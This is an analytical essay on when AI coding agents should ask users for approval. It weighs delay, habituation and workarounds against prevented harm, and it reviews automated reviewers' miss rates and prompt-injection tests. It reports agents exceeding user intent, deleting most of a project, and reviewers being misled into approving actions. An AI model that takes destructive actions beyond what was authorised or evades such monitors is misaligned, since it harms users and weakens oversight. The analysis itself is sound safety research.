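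The effort of complying was only one of three reasons Kirlappos and colleagues found for not following security rules. Some employees saw no point in a rule, often because they misunderstood the risk. They believed, for example, that nobody could recover files deleted from a USB drive. Others couldn't comply because the company's encrypted drives were too small for their files. Faster security procedures wouldn't have changed either group's behaviour.

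The size of the budget also seems to vary from person to person. *Study: 'Security Fatigue' May Weaken Digital Defenses* (Parker, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 300 American employees. Those who felt confident about security tasks, or understood the risks, were more likely to keep complying when they were worn out. The survey doesn't show that training would make other people more patient. The idea of a budget is also easier to apply afterwards than in advance, because the clearest sign that someone's budget has run out is that they have stopped complying.

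People who stop following a rule may still care about its purpose. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse use 118 interviews to describe employees who replace an unworkable rule with their own precautions. A developer does something similar if she lets her agent run tests without asking but keeps the prompt for deletions.

### When ignoring a warning is rational

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users who reject security advice are often making a sensible economic choice. Everyone who follows a piece of advice pays for it in effort, usually every day, but it helps only the few whom an attack would otherwise have harmed. Advice is therefore worth following only if

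cost of the effort < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, so even advice that stopped every attack would have to take less than about one second a day to save time overall. Herley also works through phishing, in which fake websites steal passwords. About 0.37% of users fell victim each year, which at ten hours per victim averages 2.2 minutes per user. Checking web addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, 164 times the average loss. Banks generally refunded stolen money, so careful users didn't save much money either.

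The same test works for approval prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command, and the developer needs ten hours to repair the damage from each one that runs.

| Share of dangerous commands she catches | Longest time a prompt can take and still save her time |
|---|---|
| All | 36 s |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test | 4.9 s |
| 5%, as among testers who had seen 50 or more prompts | 1.8 s |

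If each prompt takes ten seconds, reviewing prompts saves time only if the user reads them carefully. A developer who knows she no longer reads hers can therefore reasonably turn them off.

But the test counts only her own loss. If the command deletes customer records, her employer and its customers bear most of the damage, so a choice that is rational for her can be bad for them. The result also depends on rare disasters. Suppose one dangerous command in a hundred costs $1 million and the rest cost $600, which is ten hours of her time at $60 an hour. The average harm is then about $10,600, and even a reviewer who catches only 5% of dangerous commands can justify spending 32 seconds on each prompt. Herley acknowledges that nobody has good data on how often most attacks succeed, and the same is true of harmful agent actions.

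Users can also misjudge the odds, as the employees who trusted deleted files did. Herley considers much security advice beneficial and doesn't encourage people to ignore it, but he complains that the people who write it don't count the time users spend following it.

### How many users avoid the prompts

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on workarounds, from Claude Code in June 2026.

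| Workaround | Share |
|---|---|
| Had written a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Had used the mode that skips prompts, or chosen not to be asked again about a shell command | 62% of users |
| Started with prompts off | 25% of interactive sessions |

Most allow-rules are too broad, although a rule can be sensibly narrow, for example by covering only a program for tidying code. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. The second permission is nearly as broad as the first, because such a program can delete files or send data. If both figures are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

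People who are familiar with agents have this problem too. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI also allowed every command that started Python.

The 62% figure overstates how many people routinely avoid prompts, because it includes anyone who did so once. The 25% figure is a better guide to current practice, although it gives more weight to people who start many sessions. Some of those sessions may also have run on isolated machines, where an agent can do little damage. Anthropic counted which settings people used but didn't measure why they chose them, so the figures are consistent with users avoiding the burden of prompts and with users having come to trust the agent.

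### Approving less and interrupting more

Workarounds become more common with experience, which trust would explain. Anthropic studied people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%.

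One reading is that experienced users supervise less. They approve fewer actions in advance and still leave 91% of turns uninterrupted. Data from other sources are consistent with this. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from the analytics company Jellyfish Research, found little supervision in more than 80% of long-running turns.

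Anthropic prefers a different reading, that experienced users supervise differently. New users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. Stepping in late can be enough for most mistakes, since only 0.8% of the actions on the public API appeared irreversible. A developer who sees her agent editing the wrong file can stop it a minute later and lose little.

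Interrupting works less well for the actions that approval gates exist to stop. An agent can delete a folder before anyone has time to interrupt, and a user in a meeting probably isn't watching. The five most common reasons for interruptions were about getting the work done, such as supplying missing context or changing the requirements. None was about stopping a dangerous action, though the list isn't complete. So experienced users probably monitor the quality of the work closely but give up much of their protection against sudden damage.

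Other causes may also contribute to the trend. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so new users started with prompts whether they wanted them or not. Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may have trusted it more from the start. A company could test how well interruption protects people by planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands in sessions without prompts and counting how many users stop them in time.

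### What the damage reports can't tell us

Some users who turned prompts off, which is nicknamed "YOLO mode", have lost files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had caused damage.

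Automatic approval was a cause in 80 reports. It was rarely the only cause, because a missing prompt usually matters only when the agent makes a mistake. In one case, a user turned off protection against deletions so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. But prompts didn't always help the users who kept them. In 31 reports, one cause was that the prompt had too little information about what the command would do.

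To estimate the risk of turning prompts off, we would need to know how many sessions ran with prompts and how many ran without them. Dividing 80 by 290 doesn't show that automatic approval causes 28% of the damage, and comparing that 28% with the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start without prompts doesn't give the risk either. Suppose that the 80 reports all came from sessions without prompts, and the other 210 from sessions with them.

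| Share of all sessions that ran without prompts | Reports per session without prompts, compared with sessions that had them |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 times as many |
| 25% | 1.1 times as many |
| 50% | 0.4 times as many |

The 80 reports could mean that prompts prevent most damage, make almost no difference or make things worse. Nobody knows the true share of sessions, because the reports cover 13 products over two years, while Anthropic's 25% covers only one product in one month.

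Public reports are also a poor sample of what happens. Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub's issue pages, where mainly technical users post complaints. A user who read a prompt and refused the command has nothing to report, unlike one whose agent wiped a drive, so the collection leaves out the cases in which prompts worked.

The damage can be serious. Some files were permanently lost in 40% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered them. Their remedy is a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them and requires approval beforehand only for sensitive access, such as reading a password file. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as before with fewer user interactions. On 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents detected and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject it in the other three.

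### What happened when software took over the approvals

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to make workarounds unnecessary by having an automated reviewer answer approval prompts in the user's place. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After repeated blocks, the harness stops the agent or goes back to asking the user.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions by Codex agents inside OpenAI.

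| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval | 9,280 |
| Crossed the boundary, and the reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent found another way | 4 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With the reviewer, the agent stopped for the user three times instead of 720, which fits OpenAI's overall estimate of about 200 times fewer stops.

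At that rate, a task with twelve gates would stop for the user about once in twenty runs. If each wait still averaged 190.5 seconds, the average delay per run would fall from 38 minutes to about 10 seconds. Users who rarely see a prompt may take longer to notice one, but even a two-hour wait each time would add only six minutes per run on average. The reviewer also takes some time, which OpenAI tracks but hasn't published.

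Removing prompts helps most when nobody is there to answer them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and produced three sets of proposed changes. With manual approval, a single prompt at 11 p.m. could have held it up until morning. Anthropic chose this customer to promote its product, so the example shows what is possible but isn't evidence of what usually happens.

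OpenAI's snapshot is good evidence that a reviewer cuts waiting, but it covers only OpenAI's own staff, and the company warns that the ratios depend on the work and the sandbox. The snapshot also doesn't show whether any of the 713 approved actions were dangerous.

### Whether users produce more

Anthropic reports that users at businesses that adopted auto mode, its automated reviewer, produced about 25% more pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project's code). Anthropic says little about how it made the comparison. Before August 2026 people had to choose auto mode, so self-selection is a serious concern.

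A made-up company shows how large that problem could be. It has 100 heavy users, who each produce ten pull requests a week, and 100 light users, who each produce six. Three-quarters of the heavy users adopt auto mode, but only a quarter of the light users do. Adopters then average nine pull requests a week and everyone else averages seven, a 29% difference even though auto mode had no effect on anyone.

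The true effect could still be positive, since removing long waits should help people finish more work. But pull requests may be small or rejected, so 25% more of them doesn't mean 25% more useful software. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its agent does more when people leave it alone. To measure the gain properly, the company could turn on auto mode for a random half of willing users and compare how many of each group's changes were still in use a month later.

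### Whether users suffer less harm

Anthropic also compared the harm done under manual approval and auto mode, using sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026 from accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe each harmful action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

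These percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose 100,000 sessions ran in each mode, and the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. At these rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would be seriously harmful, so auto mode would have slightly more of them despite its lower percentage. Anthropic hasn't published the number of sessions or the share it flagged.

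People may also use the two modes for different work. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when a session touches live infrastructure and checks each action himself. If many users do this, manual sessions include more work that could cause serious damage, and they would look worse even if manual review were better. Anthropic also ran the flagging system and chose how to grade the sessions. The gap held at every level of severity it tested, so a cutoff chosen to favor auto mode probably doesn't explain the result, but differences in the work still might.

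Anthropic's test with planted commands is stronger evidence, because the testers and auto mode judged the same commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked 13.6%. Only six of the commands they blocked had been allowed by auto mode, so adding them as a second check would have raised the share of blocked commands by just over half a percentage point. More attentive testers might have raised it much more.

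Another test looked at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Anthropic hired the firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks, ten times each, and none succeeded against three of Anthropic's models in auto mode. But auto mode had very little left to stop, because only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average even with no prompts and no reviewer. The evidence that this kind of setup helps is clearer for OpenAI's product. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automated review, although the sandbox may account for part of the improvement.

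### What the automated reviewers still get wrong

An automated reviewer can block harmless actions and allow dangerous ones. Anthropic and Trębacz et al. published rates for both kinds of error in March and April 2026.

| Reviewer | Test | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10,000 ordinary actions by agents its staff used | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
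| Anthropic | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| OpenAI | Artificial cases of agents going too far | Missed 9.7% |
| OpenAI | Artificial prompt injections that ran code or leaked data | Missed 0.7% |

When OpenAI included other kinds of injected instructions, such as orders to delete files, the miss rate rose from 0.7% to 9.8%. The company says most of the additional misses weren't serious. Its testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving actions.

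Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", because those actions came from real work. There were only 52 such actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic later strengthened the reviewer with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The miss rate across all of Apollo's artificial attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw, fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against applying the lower figure to ordinary use.

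False alarms are less of a problem than with a human approver, because the agent usually tries something else without waiting. They do make it harder to tell whether the reviewer is useful. Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a blocked action, and Vorwerck cites this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, so Gusto could see the same figure even if its agents never tried anything dangerous.

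The software developer Simon Willison accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the planted commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools they could do damage with.

Anthropic says automated review is much safer than running with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully. Even excellent human reviewers, though, can't catch anything in sessions without prompts. If a quarter of all users' sessions run that way and dangerous actions are spread evenly, people who caught every dangerous action they saw would stop 75% of the total. An automated reviewer that covered every session and missed 17% would stop 83%.

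Auto mode won't cover every session unless the people who turned prompts off also switch to it. When Anthropic made it the default in August 2026, the company left existing choices in place, and some of those users got only a one-time message asking whether they wanted to switch.

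## Adding delay and friction to the review rule

An agent can act without asking, ask first, or do nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) compares these options for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule the meetings mentioned in it. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, then chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

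These values are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | User wants the action | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 100 | 0 |
| Ask first | 90 | 60 |
| Do nothing | 30 | 70 |

With these values, the program should do nothing if the chance that the user wants the action is below 14%, ask if it is between 14% and 86%, and act without asking if it is above 86%. If the user answers slowly, so that asking about a wanted action is worth only 70, asking is best only between 20% and 67%.

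Horvitz pointed out that such thresholds should change with the user's situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should require stronger evidence before acting. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the program should act on weaker evidence. LookOut withdrew its question if nobody answered, which did little harm because the user could still open the calendar by hand. Withdrawing a question would do more harm if an agent were halfway through replacing a library.

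### The rule, one cost at a time

A user who has given an agent a task usually wants what it proposes, so the main choice is between acting and asking. Asking costs her something every time, and it helps only when the action would do harm and she refuses it. If asking costs the same whether or not the action is harmful, Horvitz's comparison reduces to a simple rule. Review the action when

p × r × L > c + w × D + s + q × V

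The left side is the harm that the review prevents on average:

- p is the chance that the action would do harm
- r is the catch rate
- L is the loss if the harm happens

The right side is what the review costs:

- c is the cost of reviewer time
- w is the delay weight and D is the user delay, so w × D is the cost of finishing late
- s is the resumption cost
- q is the chance that the user abandons the task because of the gate, and V is what the finished task is worth to her

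We find the review threshold by dividing the right side by r × L. Suppose a harmful command would cost the developer $500, and she catches half of the harmful commands she sees. Reading a request takes her 20 seconds, and her time is worth $60 an hour. The request waits six minutes before she opens it, and each hour of delay costs $30.

| Costs included | Cost of one review | Review pays if the risk is above |
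|---|---|---|
| Reading only | $0.33 | 0.13% |
| Reading and a tenth of the wait | $0.63 | 0.25% |
| Reading and the whole wait | $3.33 | 1.33% |
| Also two minutes to get back into other work | $5.33 | 2.13% |
| Also a 1% chance of abandoning a $100 task | $6.33 | 2.53% |

The six-minute wait makes the threshold for asking ten times as high. A builder who counted only reading time would ask about a command with a 0.5% chance of harm, spending 33 cents to prevent $1.25 of expected damage. With the wait, the same review costs $3.33, more than the damage it would be expected to prevent.

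The second row describes a user who has other things to do, like the developer in her meeting. If she loses only a tenth of the six minutes, the threshold is about 0.25%, so the same command is worth reviewing after all. A builder therefore needs to know what users do during the wait as well as how long it lasts.

The rule leaves out the cost of refusing harmless actions by mistake. If the developer wrongly refuses one harmless request in twenty and each refusal costs her $20 in extra work, these mistakes add about $1 to the average cost of a review, three times the cost of reading the request.

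### When the loss is large enough to ignore the wait

A larger possible loss lowers the threshold, with or without the delay.

| Loss if the action does harm | Threshold, reading only | Threshold, reading and a six-minute wait |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1 in 750 | 1 in 75 |
| $5,000 | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 750 |
| $1 million | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 150,000 |

The wait makes the threshold ten times as high in every row, but it changes the decision only for actions whose risk lies between the two columns. Suppose a command has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying a customer database worth $1 million. Reviewing it prevents $500 of damage on average. At $30 an hour, the review would cost more than it saves only if the developer kept the agent waiting for more than 16 hours.

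So for payments and large deletions, builders can usually skip the calculation and keep requiring approval. Delay matters most for the many ordinary commands where both the risk and the possible loss are modest, and the chance of harm is also hardest to judge for those. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model classify 125 agent actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. People might disagree less, but a builder who sets a threshold of 1.33% can't expect to know whether every command falls above or below it.

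### When a review also delays other people's work

The rule counts the delay only to the task under review. If one security colleague approves requests for a whole department, every minute she spends on one request also holds up the requests behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, include that cost in their threshold for checking AI drafts:

lowest risk worth reviewing = θ ÷ (κ × K)

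K is the loss from an error that gets through, κ measures how quickly review reduces the remaining risk, and θ is the loss from using reviewer time, including the delay to everything else in the queue. More checking lengthens the queue, which raises θ and makes checking less worthwhile. The model's solution is the point where these effects balance.

In one numerical example, risky drafts become more common and the review threshold rises from about 11% to 33%, so the reviewer lets more drafts of intermediate risk through unchecked just when there are more of them. That is sensible if her hours are fixed, but the company could also add a second reviewer. The example shows how the model behaves and uses no workplace data.

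AI reviewers seem able to follow a rule like this when they are told how much time a check takes and how much a missed error wastes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI model check AI drafts in 540 separate sessions. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worth doing when the chance of an error was above 27 ÷ 600 = 4.5%. Almost every review checked either everything or nothing, and the switch from nothing to everything came near that threshold. At a stated error rate of 5%, where the expected time lost was nearly the same either way, 54% of the reviews checked every line. The model was given the error rate, which nobody can give an agent's harness for a real command.

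### What a minute of waiting is worth

The simplest way to price waiting time is at the user's wage, which works if the user sits idle until the agent continues. If a developer who earns $60 an hour does nothing else for six minutes, the wait costs $6. It costs less if she does other useful work in the meantime, and more if customers or colleagues need the result.

Transport planners have put a monetary value on delay for decades. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2025) values travel time as a percentage of hourly income and gives a range for testing how much the choice of value affects the results. The first version, from 1997, valued waiting time separately. The guidance notes that safety rules sometimes slow travel. Approval gates involve a similar trade-off between safety and delay.

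Ride-hailing experiments measure what people will pay to avoid a wait. *The Value of Time in the United States* (Goldszmidt, List and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Lyft randomly varied the prices and waiting times it showed 3.7 million customers in 13 American cities. A 1% longer wait reduced bookings by about 0.043%, and a 1% higher price by about 0.59%. A 1% longer wait therefore reduced bookings as much as a price increase of about 0.073%.

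UChicago News' *For Lyft users, time is money* puts the average ride at $13.83 and the average wait at 3.08 minutes. At those averages, 1.8 extra seconds of waiting mattered as much as one extra cent, or nearly $20 an hour. Goldszmidt and colleagues estimate $19.38 in 2015 dollars, about 75% of the average after-tax wage. US government agencies were valuing time at between a third and a half of the wage.

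Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2024) found in *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* that people in Prague valued waiting time at $13.21 an hour on average. They used 1.9 million ride requests from a platform where drivers bid for each trip, so customers could often choose between a cheaper ride and a quicker one. The quarter of customers who valued time most valued it about 3.5 times as much as the quarter who valued it least. Most of that variation came from lasting differences between people that time of day and location didn't explain.

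Here is how the choice of price affects the invented $500 example:

| Price of an hour's wait | Cost of six minutes | Review pays if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| $13.21 (riders in Prague) | $1.32 | 0.66% |
| $19.38 (riders in the US) | $1.94 | 0.91% |
| $30 (the original example) | $3.00 | 1.33% |
| $60 (the developer's full hourly value) | $6.00 | 2.53% |

The highest threshold is nearly four times the lowest, but even the lowest is at least five times the threshold that ignores the wait. A rough price for the wait is therefore much better than none, and a product could let each user adjust it, as LookOut let its users set their own values.

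These figures may not apply well to agents. Riders knew roughly how long they would wait, and many could read messages or finish getting ready, so Goldszmidt and colleagues suggest their estimate may be too low for less comfortable waits. They also found that riders valued time 50% more in rush hour, and valued each minute more when the wait was longer. But the longest delay they set was at least four extra minutes, so we can learn little from it about a two-hour wait for approval. A developer who spends the first hour of that wait in a meeting may lose nothing during that hour.

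### When a deadline makes the cost jump

A single price per hour of delay doesn't work when there is a deadline. Suppose a software release is due at 5:00 p.m., being late costs $2,000, and the agent would finish at 4:30 if it didn't have to wait for approval. It needs approval from the security colleague in the earlier example, who answers 80% of requests after five minutes and the rest after two hours.

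The average wait is 28 minutes, less than the half-hour to spare, but one release in five is still late, so the gate costs $400 on average. If the action could do $500 of damage and the colleague catches half of harmful actions, the review prevents at most $250 of expected loss, even if harm is certain. Refusing the action would then be better than waiting for the review. If the colleague always answered in 28 minutes, no release would be late and the only loss would be the time spent reading.

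For work with a deadline, w × D should therefore be the chance of missing the deadline multiplied by the cost of missing it.

### Counting each minute once

User delay includes the time someone spends reading the request, so a builder can easily count those seconds twice. Suppose the developer is at her desk and answers in 20 seconds. Her time as a reviewer costs 33 cents. If the builder also prices the delay at her wage, the review appears to cost 67 cents and the threshold doubles to 0.27%, though she lost only 20 seconds.

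The delay weight should cover only costs not already counted in the reviewer's reading time, such as the cost to a customer who gets the result later. At $30 an hour, that customer's 20 seconds are worth 17 cents, which can be added. In the $500 example, the six minutes end when the developer opens the request, so they don't overlap with her reading time.

If a colleague approves the request while the developer waits idly, both people's time counts. If the developer works on something else, her wage counts only for the time she loses switching tasks.

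The model of shared attention by Wang, Liu and Wang counts the burden of a notification separately from the burden of answering it. If an agent withdraws its question, the model counts only the notification. A harness could do the same when an agent withdraws an approval request it no longer needs, since the developer may already have looked at her phone and lost her place, even though she never read the command.

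### Why a lower threshold can prevent less harm

The examples so far use a 50% catch rate, but measured rates vary widely. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people reviewing an agent's actions as it worked approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond what the user wanted, so they caught about 60%. The testers hired by Anthropic caught 13.6%, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

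| Catch rate | Review pays if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 1.3% |
| 13.6% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 13.3% |

These thresholds use the same $3.33 cost and $500 loss as before. When people catch less, reviewing moderately risky actions stops being worthwhile.

But the threshold also affects the catch rate, because a lower threshold produces more prompts and so more habituation. In Turan's simulation with the 125 actions, the reviewer catches everything up to a fixed number of prompts. Each further prompt lowers the catch rate by two percentage points until it reaches 20%.

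| Prompts before the reviewer tires | Share of actions sent to review that lets least danger through | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending everything to the reviewer let more danger through than sending about two-thirds. Turan says this follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and how fast they tire is also assumed. The best share would differ for an agent with fewer dangerous actions, since Turan chose the 125 actions to be difficult and two-thirds of them needed approval or blocking.

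Some evidence suggests that reviewers become less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate for this code rose by 14.5 percentage points, while their approval of code written by people fell. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The study didn't plant errors to see what reviewers missed, so it can't rule out that they had learned which agent code to trust. Reviews also took 3.5 times as long to arrive, even though reviewers were apparently scrutinizing the code less.

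An invented example shows how delay and friction change the rule. In a month, a team's agents propose 50 actions that each have a 4% chance of doing harm and 450 that each have a 0.2% chance. On average, two actions in the first group and 0.9 in the second are harmful. Each harmful action costs $500.

| Policy | Prompts | Catch rate | Harmful actions stopped | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
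| Review only the riskier group | 50 | 60% | 1.2 | $600 |
| Review both, if attention held up | 500 | 60% | 1.74 | $870 |
| Review both, with attention falling | 500 | 30% | 0.87 | $435 |
| The same, with a quarter of reviews switched off | 375 | 30% | 0.65 | $326 |

Reviewing both groups prevents more damage than a review with a tenth of the prompts only if people still catch at least 41% of harmful actions. If the extra prompts halve the catch rate, the team prevents $165 less damage. A builder who counts only reading time and assumes a fixed catch rate would still review both groups, because each extra prompt would seem to prevent 60 cents of damage for 33 cents of reading.

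The last row adds workarounds, which remove reviews of risky actions as well as harmless ones. Zhong and colleagues conclude from their damage reports that too many uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. Even rules that users write deliberately can leave gaps. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports that, among the first 94 people analysed, those who wrote their own permission rules blocked 25 percentage points less unwanted activity than those who relied on prompts.

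The downside of adding a prompt therefore includes the harmful commands it causes users to miss at other prompts. A company that adds prompts after every missed command can make the next miss more likely. It would do better to estimate what share of harmful commands users catch at several prompting thresholds, for instance by planting test commands, and compare the total damage prevented at each.

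### When stopping the agent saves time

Unlike the stops discussed so far, a check partway through a task can save time overall. If an agent makes a mistake early and nobody notices until the end, it may have to redo most of the work. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) calculates when such checks are worthwhile. They differ from approval prompts in that the user judges the work so far instead of the next action, but both stop the agent until the user answers.

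They first watched eight people use agents for tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Most people looked at the final result, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while the agent redid the work from there. Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and will next check after step j. The expected time for the rest of the task is

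T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × B(j) + the sum, over each step m from i + 1 to j, of P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + B(m − 1)]

B(j) is the expected time from step j to the end if the user times all later checks to minimize it. If there is no error, the check adds only its own time and the agent carries on from j. If the first error is at step m, the user looks through steps i + 1 to m and corrects it, and the agent redoes steps m to j. The calculation then continues from m − 1, the last step known to be right. A program can solve this by starting at the last step, where there is always a check, and working backwards.

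A simplified example shows why the position of the error matters. An agent edits an image in 12 steps of 10 seconds each. Each check takes the user 10 seconds, and finding a mistake takes her 3 seconds per step reviewed. The times include a second check after the agent redoes its work, but not the time to explain the correction, which is the same either way.

| | Check only at the end | Check after steps 4, 8 and 12 |
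|---|---|---|
| Error at step 2 | 256 s | 196 s |
| Error at step 12 | 186 s | 182 s |
| No error | 130 s | 150 s |

The extra checks save the agent from redoing eight steps when the error comes early, but save only some searching when it comes at the last step. When there is no error, they only add 20 seconds.

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people from a university community, using a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. Each person did all three kinds of task both with the schedule and with checks only at the end, and the error came at the same point in each pair. Tasks took an average of 264.7 seconds with checks only at the end and 228.9 seconds with the schedule, or 13.5% less. The schedule saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

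People spent more time on checks in total, but each check was 38% quicker because they had fewer steps to consider. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow. These responses are quite different from the complaints about approval prompts, probably because there were few checks and people often found something wrong when they did them.

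Every trial in the comparison contained an error. At the error rates that Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of tasks would have no errors. If the extra checks added 20 seconds to each error-free task, the average time saved would fall from 36 seconds to about 17. But an agent that is equally reliable at every step makes its first error early more often than late, which favours checking. The study compared the schedule with only one alternative, so it doesn't show that people would do worse with checks at regular intervals.

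The bigger limitation for approval gates is that the participants were sitting at the screen. In the twelve-gate example, the average wait was 190.5 seconds. One extra check with that wait would add more than five times as much time as the schedule saved. In the model, a user's absence has the same effect as a slower check, so the best schedule puts checks farther apart.

Longer tasks can justify longer waits. Suppose an agent will run for two hours, and a check after ten minutes would delay it by another ten. If the check finds a mistake that would have spoiled the remaining 110 minutes, it saves a net 100 minutes. The check saves time on average if the chance of such a mistake is above about 9%, assuming the user always spots it. An early check of the plan or the first results can therefore be worthwhile even if the user is slow to answer.

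These checks are less useful when agents make fewer errors. The simulated agents made errors on 12.5% of shopping steps, 9% of image-editing steps and 7% of game steps. When Zhou and colleagues varied the error rate for a 16-step task, the model placed checks after nearly every step at error rates of 30% or more, but only at the end at 1%.

But better agents also take on longer tasks. The average coding session in TraceLab had 101 tool calls, and an agent that gets 99% of calls right would finish only about 36% of sessions that long without an error. Intermediate checks could then save time again. The model probably overstates how many checks a coding agent needs, because the agent in the model never notices its own mistakes, while a real one can run tests and fix what fails.

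As agents improve, the case for stopping them depends more on the size of the possible loss. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying checks that are mandatory for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. The developer should still review a command that could destroy a $1 million database when the chance of harm is 1%, even though a check at that error rate wouldn't save her any time.

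## Whether delay is counted when review thresholds are set

In the $500 example, a builder who ignored a six-minute wait would set the review threshold at a tenth of the right level. Whether builders make that mistake depends on what they count as the cost of a review. The questions for each rule or guide are whether it mentions user delay, whether it puts a number on the delay, and whether that number changes which actions go to a person. A guide that only warns about stalled agents won't reduce the number of prompts a developer gets.

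The two tables below show whether delay is counted in three kinds of source: papers, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, on when an AI system should consult a person; widely used guidance; and OpenAI's accounts of its own practice. The sources aren't a random sample and were deliberately chosen to include models that count delay, so the share giving each answer is weak evidence of how common that answer is in the field. For papers, the tables cover only the cost rule itself, and some papers may discuss waiting elsewhere.

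### What the research models count

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give one of the simplest rules. An AI model makes a prediction, such as whether a hotel guest will cancel, and then either acts on it or hands the decision to a person. It should hand over when its chance of being right is below

1 − (labour cost ÷ cost of an error)

Labour cost means the time and effort of the person who takes over. If an error is four times as bad as handing over, the model should hand over whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. If waiting makes handing over twice as bad, the threshold should fall to 50%. If it stays at 75%, every case between 50% and 75% goes to a person unnecessarily.

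AI models can follow review thresholds that count delay or ones that don't. The researchers trained a small model on worked examples that treated an error as 2 to 50 times as bad as handing over, and it then chose the less bad option almost every time. To count delay, a builder would only have to change that ratio.

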